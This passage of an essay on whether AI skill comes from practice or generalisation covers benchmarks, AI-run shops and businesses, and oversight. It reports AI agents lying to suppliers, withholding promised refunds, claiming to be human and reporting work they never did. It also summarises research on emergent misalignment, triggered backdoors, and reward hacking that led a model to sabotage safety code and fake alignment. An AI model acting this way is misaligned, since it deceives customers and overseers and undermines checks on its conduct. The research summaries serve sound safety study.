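Here h is the number of actions needed by a mid-ranked human among those who finished the level, and a is the number the AI needed. If the human needed 10 actions, an AI that needed 20 scores 25% and one that needed 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, using fewer actions than the human earns a small bonus, and later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking for longer does not lower a model's score.

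The best score rose more than a hundredfold between March and September 2026:

| Model | Score on the private games, official harness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at release, March) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% |

Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives the second, third and fourth scores, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the Opus 5 score, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the last. At launch, the Foundation used a stricter baseline, the second-best of ten players, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%.

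Astra's score of 62.7% probably means that it mastered most of what it scored on and failed to finish much of the rest. Finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human could also produce this score, but ARC Prize observed that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it has worked out the rules.

### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

To play a game, a language model needs surrounding software called a harness. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that the harness controls the model's context and memory, provides its tools, organises its planning and allocates calls to the model. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve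 the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

OpenAI had shown in July how much this matters, using GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move from what remained. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 earned its score on the harder private games.

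Astra's scores on the private games depended on both the harness and the amount of reasoning that the testers allowed:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. It also corrects The Next Web's earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. On 28 October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still reported the same two figures for Astra.

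The Standard score is the right one for comparing models. But the adapter's score seems fairer as a measure of whether the system can handle an unfamiliar game, because people also keep their train of thought from one move to the next. Chollet accepted general settings that any customer can use, but objected to harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. Researchers at Duke University had built such a harness while studying a few public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. Much of the competence on the first game came from the researchers, so the 97.1% is poor evidence that the model could generalise.

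The Standard harness also makes the trend harder to interpret, because good notes can raise a model's score. Astra invented a shorthand for recording where objects were, which control moved which object and what to do next. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely. Some of Astra's lead may reflect better note-taking rather than faster learning, although an employer would value both.

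Trouble reading the grids may also have held earlier models back. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated five of the public games as short strings of text, and humans no longer needed fewer steps than models on these versions. The imitation was rough, since some of the puzzles are inherently spatial. The Foundation argues that perception wasn't the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 could score 97.1% with the Duke harness. However, that harness let the model write code to analyse earlier frames, which could have compensated for poor perception.

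With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the Foundation paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game solved.

### Practising on similar games

An AI company could train a model on thousands of games it has made to resemble ARC-AGI-3. The Foundation believes that something like this happened, by accident or on purpose, with the two earlier versions of its test. In those versions, the solver sees a few pairs of grids and has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. Developers can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check its solutions and train on the reasoning that worked, and they can repeat this for millions of puzzles.

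Some evidence supports the Foundation's suspicion. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, it presented the grids as plain numbers, without naming the benchmark or explaining what the numbers stood for. In its reasoning, the model still matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as the benchmark's colour code does. The model had evidently been trained on data from the benchmark, although this doesn't show how much the data helped.

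The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to make such practice less useful by publishing only 25 games and giving the 110 private ones mostly different mechanics. But a developer can still copy the format, and every model released since the spring of 2026 could have benefited from practice on similar games. The Decoder raises this possibility for Opus 5 and reports results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. The newer model stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. One would expect this pattern from such practice, but the results don't show what data Anthropic used, and a difference on one unusual game could easily be due to chance.

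Even if OpenAI did train Astra on 10,000 lookalike games, Astra would still have had to discover the rules of each private game for itself, as DeepMind's AdA did in its simulated world. It would then have generalised from one game to another, but its method of exploring small grid games would have come from practice. An employer would care whether that method also helps with an unfamiliar accounting program or a new supplier. ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether it does, because its games are deterministic and each has a fixed goal. ARC Prize acknowledges these limits and says it is "not claiming that it is AGI".

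Even so, the result counts against the view that language models can only reproduce what they have memorised. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper had argued in the spring that models still depended on task-specific training, because they reasoned well only where they had plenty of knowledge and a way to check their answers. Either Astra has largely overcome that limit in small artificial worlds, or practising on some games is enough for a model to learn others very efficiently. Either way, developers need less training for each new game than they did a year earlier.

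### Paid work with a clear brief

OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025 to test models on paid work. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and include drafting a legal brief and writing a nursing care plan. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied the reference files. Other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

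The best model in the original GDPval test, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, so the large improvement on ARC-AGI-3 cannot be compared with a published change on GDPval.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, tested AI systems on 240 freelance projects, including architectural plans, product animations and video games. Freelancers had needed an average of about 29 hours for each project. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. The best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5%). Claude Opus 4.5 later succeeded on nine (3.75%). Common faults included damaged files, missing parts and amateurish work.

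The two tests measured different things, so results of 47.6% and 2.5% within a month of each other could both be right. A GDPval task takes an expert about seven hours on average and usually ends in a document, spreadsheet or presentation. The Remote Labor Index has longer projects and much more visual work, which models of the time could hardly inspect properly. The systems tested are all several generations older than Astra, so neither test gives a current estimate of how much paid work AI can do.

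Both tests leave out much of what makes a job different from a task. In GDPval, an expert has already decided what needs doing, collected the relevant files and described the result. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 shorter prompts that left it to work out more of the context, its performance fell. The Remote Labor Index excluded projects that required teamwork or talking to the client along the way. An accountant at the cleaning company from the earlier example may have to notice that a van has disappeared from the car park and learn from the owner that he sold it in February, and a test that supplied the sale document would remove this difficult part of the work.

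Errors also carry over from one task to the next. If ten tasks depend on each other and an AI does each one acceptably 83% of the time, it completes all ten only about 16% of the time, assuming nobody catches its mistakes. This calculation can't simply use the GDPval score, because work can be worse than an expert's and still be acceptable. But it shows why an employer who would give an AI single assignments might not leave it in charge of the accounts for a year.

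### Scores that rise together

Models' scores on unrelated tests tend to improve together, which may mean that models are acquiring a general ability that would help with jobs nobody has tested. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto analysed dozens of language models and found that a single dimension accounted for about 80% of the variation in their scores on standard tests. A model that was good at mathematics was usually also good at general knowledge and programming.

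Correlation alone can't distinguish the two approaches, though. Suppose a company releases three models and gives each one more practice at both law and accounting than the last. Their scores are 30, 50 and 70 in law and 20, 40 and 60 in accounting. These scores are perfectly correlated even if practice at law never helped with accounting. In real models, size, the amount of training text and the number of practice environments tend to increase together. Controlled experiments are better evidence. Xi and colleagues ran experiments of this kind and found that small models transferred little between environments.

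Uneven ability is the main evidence on the other side. Reed argues that models become good at whatever they get to practise, and gives board games as an example. Claude could write persuasive advice about Dominion, a popular card game, but wasn't very good at playing it. Models had read a lot about Dominion but played it little. Reed thinks most jobs are like this.

Some of this unevenness has turned out to be less fundamental than it looked. In the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol could prove a famous mathematical conjecture but scored 7.8% on simple puzzle games, largely because the harness discarded its earlier reasoning. OpenAI also points to a demonstration in which the same model beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The first Slay the Spire was well known, so the sequel wasn't entirely unfamiliar, but the model did have to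 play the game rather than just describe it.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because a general ability can account for most of the differences between models while each model remains surprisingly bad at a few things. An employer can choose single tasks from the many that a model does well, but in a whole role, a serious weakness in one part can ruin the rest. Tests in which models run vending machines have supplied some good examples.

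### Vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published Vending-Bench in February 2025. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, which costs $2 a day, without human help. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. Each step is easy, but a run can take 2,000 messages, so the test mainly measures whether the agent stays sensible over a long period.

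Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one human who tried. Its worst run ended below $500, and most models collapsed in at least one run. A typical collapse began when the agent assumed that an order had arrived before it had. In one case, Claude concluded that it had closed the business, found that its account was still being charged the daily fee, and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime.

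Vending-Bench 2 followed in November 2025. A run lasts a simulated year, and some suppliers overcharge, deliver late or go out of business. Gemini 3 Pro led at first with about $5,478, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,018 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000, so the best of these results was roughly 13% of that. Opus 4.6 also lied to suppliers about its other orders and promised customers refunds that it didn't pay. It had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and the simulation had no penalty for these tactics like those a real market might impose.

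In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs tested an AI model on a real business. In the spring of 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the products, set the prices and talked to customers, while Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge. After about a month, the shop's assets had fallen from $1,000 to less than $800. Claudius was good at finding unusual products, but it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, gave discounts to anyone who argued for them and ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15. For a day or so around 1 April, it also claimed to be a person and said it would make deliveries in a blue blazer.

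Most of these mistakes came from the model's tendency to please customers, which is reasonable for an assistant but bad for a shopkeeper. Training for one role made the model worse at another, which is an example of negative transfer outside the laboratory.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on newer models and had better tools for tracking stock and customers. Anthropic also appointed a second AI, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. The shop expanded to New York and London, and few weeks still ended in a loss. Seymour doesn't seem to have contributed much to this improvement. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour approved requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it gave out more refunds and store credit. On some nights, the two agents had long exchanges about eternity. Anthropic thought simple procedures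 had helped more, such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

Human oversight remained necessary. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire him as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. In a separate trial at *The Wall Street Journal*, reporters persuaded the AI to give away its stock, including a PlayStation, and used forged board documents to remove its chief executive. That machine lost more than $1,000. An AI manager with the same model and character as its subordinate is likely to share its weaknesses, so it adds less than a second person would.

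AI agents can also make up progress when nobody is physically present to check. Dataconomy's *A reporter let AI agents run a fake company and chaos followed* (2025) describes how a journalist set up a start-up, HurumoAI, in which he was the only human. Its AI employees quickly produced plans for development, user tests and marketing, but he found that much of the work they reported had never happened.

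### Skyfall's three businesses

Skyfall AI's trial is the closest so far to putting an AI in charge of an existing company. Two of Skyfall's founders previously built Maluuba, a research company that Microsoft bought in 2017. The company began with a simulator, which broadly fits Ngo's argument. In late 2025 it published Mini Amusement Parks, a game about running a theme park, and found that human players did several times better than the leading language-model agents.

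In July 2026, Skyfall AI announced that it would buy a small software company for up to $1 million and try to double its revenue within six months. Humans would sign the purchase documents, set up the AI systems and bank accounts, and file taxes, while the AI would do everything else. Skyfall argued that language models can't foresee the consequences of business decisions, and said it was building a model that would simulate thousands of possible actions and their long-term effects. One founder called automating a chief executive "a herculean effort", but expected it to become possible soon.

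By November, Skyfall AI had acquired three businesses. A network of AI agents called Steve runs all three. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports results that the company supplied. Monthly revenue at one business had risen by 127.7%. At another it was still 3% below its level at the time of purchase, and the third was too new to judge.

In this account, the human role is larger than the one Skyfall described in July, because a human owner now sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. This may well be prudent, but a person is then doing the part of the job that Ngo thought hardest to train for, and Steve's work seems closer to that of a capable operations department than to that of a chief executive.

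The agents also had trouble working together. During a website update, a growth agent assigned a job to an engineering agent, and the two kept passing it back and forth. One of them lacked the access to make the change. Steve eventually changed its own rules and added a coordinating agent to settle such disputes. This is a small example of an AI organisation correcting itself, and it supports Ngo's old objection to Drexler that separate services would need something to coordinate them.

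The revenue figures are weak evidence that Steve manages well. The report gives revenue but not profit, and growth can come from advertising that costs more than it earns. Small companies' revenue also fluctuates. For a hypothetical business that takes in $4,000 a month, an increase of 127.7% is about $5,100, which a couple of new corporate customers could provide. Nobody knows how the same three businesses would have done under a competent human owner. Separating skill from luck would require many more businesses, some run by people for comparison.

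### From a small business to a large firm

Companies like these have hardly any organisation to lead. BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026) reports that Skyfall wanted its first purchase to be a business that the owner ran alone or with one to five workers, who would receive a generous payment to leave. UNLEASH's *The AI CEO experiment is testing the wrong thing* (2026) argues that running such a small company leaves out the chief executive's real work. Skyfall's founder classed meetings, budgets and coordinating teams as operations, which an AI could take over. According to the article, however, these are how hundreds of people come to understand and act on one person's decision. In a large firm, a sound decision can fail because a middle manager misreports it or because staff expect the new policy not to last.

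This objection fits what Bandiera and colleagues found, since the chief executives they studied spent most of their time with other people. Skyfall's founder also concedes to BetaKit that even his planned models can't replicate how people manage human relationships. But the objection assumes the firm still has hundreds of employees. A company made up mostly of AI agents might need far less persuasion, and its chief executive could read every message its agents sent. Such a company would have other coordination problems, as the website update showed, and would still have to deal with human customers, regulators and investors.

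The trials therefore test some of the premises about chief executives better than others. They are fairly good evidence that a language model can do many ordinary business tasks without first practising at thousands of companies, since Claudius and Steve both started with skills that their models had learned elsewhere. They also show that these skills can be too shallow for the role, and that people improved the results by adding procedures, tools and approvals. Nobody has yet reported an AI closing a factory, negotiating with a union or choosing a strategy whose results took three years to appear.

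Success with small firms could still help developers reach larger ones, and Skyfall plans to buy bigger companies later. An AI that ran thousands of small software businesses could pool their records for training. Those records would contain a lot about pricing, advertising and customer support, but very little about managing a company of 10,000 people.

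## What the difference means for oversight

If developers train an AI on the work it will do, people can grade that work during training and penalise misconduct before any customer sees it. If the AI relies on generalisation, much of its work will be of kinds that nobody graded. An AI that runs a business will eventually face a situation it never practised in training, as Claudius did when an employee reported shoplifting. Its skills and its good conduct both have to carry over to such situations, and one can carry over without the other. For example, an AI might negotiate well with new suppliers but lie to them.

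### How far a clean record reaches

Suppose a company wants to know how often its bookkeeping AI falsifies a figure. People check 3,000 finished tasks, chosen at random, and find no falsified figures. If the AI falsified figures in a proportion q of such tasks, the chance of this clean record would be

(1 − q)^3000

This falls below 5% once q exceeds about 0.1%, so the company can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower than that.

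Now suppose the company also lets the AI negotiate with suppliers. Negotiation makes up a fifth of the AI's work, and nobody has checked it. The record sets no statistical limit on misconduct in negotiation, so the upper limit on the overall rate is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 100%, or 20.08%. Checking three million bookkeeping tasks instead of 3,000 would lower it only to 20.00%. The true rate is probably much lower, but any reason for thinking so has to depend on a belief about how the AI generalises.

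Grading can also fail on the practised task itself. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022) describes a simulated claw that people were training to grab a ball. It learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, which looked like grabbing, so they rewarded it. Developers can correct mistakes like this more easily when they know which task to check. Here they could add a second camera, but they can't add checks for a task they haven't thought of.

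### Ngo and Christiano on relying on generalisation

Ngo discussed this problem with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ngo described an agent trained in a simulation unlike the real world. Its developers could carefully reward honesty and obedience inside the simulation, but they would never have graded how it treated a real customer. Christiano answered that relying on generalisation alone would put developers in a bad position, and that they should also tune the model on real situations.

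That is good advice, and it amounts to adding some of the task-based approach for safety. But developers turn to generalisation partly because real situations are scarce. If there are too few chief executives to teach an AI the job, there may also be too few to show how it behaves in the job. Checking conduct can take less data than teaching skill, though. A board may need three years to find out whether a strategy worked, but it can find out within a day whether the AI misreported last month's sales.

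In another exchange, the two disagreed about what an AI is likely to learn from its rewards. Ngo thought that early in training it would know little about its overseers and might not even have the concept of a reward, so following instructions would be more natural to learn. Christiano replied that models already seemed to respond to quirks in how people graded them. He worried about both an AI that tries to get high reward and one that has acquired some arbitrary aim. Either could behave well for a long time, so developers couldn't tell by comparing results which training method had produced a trustworthy system.

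Christiano said he often argued with pessimists that the chance of a good outcome, if people really tried, was at least 25% or 50%, and with optimists that it was at most 50% or 75%. These figures are judgements, and they span a wide range. He was more hopeful about a series of short hops, in which a model stays helpful as it becomes moderately more capable and then helps to train the next one. Each hop would still rely on generalisation, but over a smaller distance.

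### Which goals carry over

The goals a system learns can differ from the reward rule used to train it. Ngo defines a system's goals as the outcomes it consistently represents as valuable, and expects the goals that generalise best to be those that training reinforced in many environments. Some, such as honesty, are goals the developers intended. Others, such as looking productive, come from what graders reward, and some, such as making money, are useful almost everywhere.

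Training models on thousands of varied environments helps skills to transfer, and it can also spread a fault that the graders share. A trick that works only in one accounting exercise will earn nothing in the others. But if the same language model marks the written work in every environment and gives higher marks to a confident tone, training will reward confidence in accounting, law and medicine, whether or not the answer justifies it. Developers could reduce the problem by varying the graders as well as the tasks.

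Ngo expected intended goals to guide systems' behaviour at first, while people noticed and penalised behaviour that departed from them. He thought this would change once systems understood their own training well enough to earn high rewards while pursuing other goals. This step is the most speculative part of the argument.

### The safety case for services

Drexler hoped to avoid much of the problem by giving each AI service a bounded task. He argued that strong optimisation can make a system safer because it removes whatever the task doesn't require, just as designing a car for racing leaves no room for a busload of passengers. If developers penalise a system for the computing it uses, training should remove abilities that don't improve its performance enough to justify that computing. In 2019 he wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path.

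Language models have not supported this argument. A model sold as a translator may also be able to plan a delivery route. The argument assumed that unrelated abilities would add expense, but once many products share one pretrained model, removing those abilities may cost more than leaving them in. Drexler did describe extracting a compact system for one task from a more general one, which is a possible remedy.

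Drexler's controls on what goes into and out of a service have aged better. An operator can deny a translation service internet access and erase its memory after every document, however much the service knows. Operators can also watch which other services a system calls on. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would normally consult a service about cooking or delivery, but a request for help with making neurotoxins should set off an alarm. He also wanted services to check one another, with one proposing a plan and a rival criticising it. These controls limit the harm a badly behaved system can do, though they don't make it well-intentioned.

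*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* presents Ngo's main objection as a dilemma. Powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. The coordinator needed to combine them might also have to run for months to carry out a complicated plan, which would make its task hard to keep bounded. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them.

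Ngo thought competition would push companies in this direction. A chief executive might get strategic advice from one AI and have another carry it out. Once she can no longer improve on either, the company has little reason to keep her. It may then combine the separate systems and tell the result to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

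Drexler accepted that combinations of services could behave as an agent, and called it a real concern that this might happen unintentionally. But he denied that it was the natural result of combining them. Services can compete, and a client who distrusts one can ask its rival, which isn't possible with a single agent. Ngo also thought systems of services were much less likely than unified agents to cause an existential catastrophe, but he expected unified agents to overtake them eventually. They disagreed mostly about whether systems of services could survive that competition.

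### Training on insecure code

Drexler's argument was about what a system can do. Experiments since 2025 have raised a different worry, that training a model on a narrow task can change how it behaves everywhere else.

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For example, it praised the idea of AI enslaving humans and gave dangerous advice to somebody who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions the rate was about 6%, so the 20% isn't typical of the model's behaviour. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment.

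In the comparison runs, training on secure code had no such effect, and training on insecure code had no noticeable effect when the user had asked for it to teach a class on computer security. The code was just as flawed in that case, so writing flawed code can't alone have caused the effect. The model seems to have learned something from the apparent intention behind the code, and an assistant that secretly harms its users in one way might well harm them in others.

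Betley's team also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. The model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when the trigger was present and almost always harmless when it was absent. An evaluator who didn't know the trigger would have passed the model, no matter how many ordinary questions she asked.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) investigated why the damage is broad but uneven. They varied the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. They also compared the model's internal activity before and after the narrow training. The changes on the training prompts had a moderate to high overlap with those on the evaluation questions. This fits the idea that training had altered something the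 model uses for many purposes.

Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity as it read a question, measured before the narrow training, could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If this holds for larger models and other kinds of training, developers could identify before training which questions to check for misaligned answers.

### When cheating spreads

No company would choose to train its assistant on secretly sabotaged code, but one could easily encourage reward hacking by accident. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, examines the consequences of reward hacking.

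The researchers first gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making the program exit early with a signal that the grader counts as success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real programming environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at the same point in training it got worse on all of their measures of misalignment. Without being trained to do so, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time when asked to work on code for AI safety research, including a tool for detecting this kind of cheating, and it reasoned about how to appear aligned in half of its responses to simple questions about its goals.

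Anthropic's researchers had taught the model the tricks and picked environments where those tricks worked, so 12% isn't an estimate for ordinary products. But the study shows that the effect can arise from realistic training tasks, without any examples written to be malicious.

Ordinary safety training only partly fixed the misalignment. After training with human feedback on chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in chats but remained misaligned when it worked as a programming agent. As with the bookkeeping record, good behaviour on the graded kind of work was little evidence of good behaviour on the other kind.

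Several other remedies worked better. Developers can stop the cheating by repairing the environments or penalising the tricks, and they can make the safety training more varied. They can also tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75–90%. Betley's computer-security class example suggests that when the instructions permit a trick, a model can learn it without also learning to deceive the people it works for.

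Inoculation prompting doesn't stop the cheating itself, so a customer who needs working software would still be badly served. It also requires developers to suspect in advance that a task rewards cheating. It is best thought of as a backup for flaws that developers fail to remove.

### Good conduct can spread too

If a little bad training can affect a model's behaviour so widely, good training might too, and there is some evidence that it does. Ngo gives the example of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned with human feedback. It followed instructions much more consistently than the original. OpenAI's researchers reported in 2022 that it could also follow instructions in languages other than English and answer questions about code, although both were rare in the fine-tuning data.

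Researchers at OpenAI also found in 2025 that fine-tuning an emergently misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behaviour. That is encouraging for a company that discovers the problem in time. But the model had behaved well before the bad training, and restoring earlier behaviour is probably easier than teaching new behaviour. Anthropic's result with chat-like prompts is a reason not to assume that good conduct will carry over to every kind of work, so safety training seems to need the same variety as training for skills.

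### Does training one task at a time keep a model narrow?

Each copy of AlphaZero could play only one game, so its training had no other behaviour to affect. A developer who builds a separate network for each job in this way still gets most of the containment that Drexler described.

Fine-tuning a language model is different because the model already has thousands of other abilities stored in the same weights. Training it on one task may add little skill at others, as Xi and colleagues found with small models, but still change how it uses the skills it already has. Betley's model did not need to learn anything new to give dangerous advice. So a developer who trains a model on a single task and grades every example still has little evidence that the effects stayed within that task.

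Developers could fine-tune a separate copy for each job, which would stop a fault in the programming copy from reaching the one that does the accounts. But the fault could still spread to other tasks within the same copy. A programming agent also reads emails, handles passwords and reports on its own work, and it may behave badly in any of these tasks even if its developers graded only the code. A team therefore has a reason to test the model's honesty in other work before and after adding a new programming environment.
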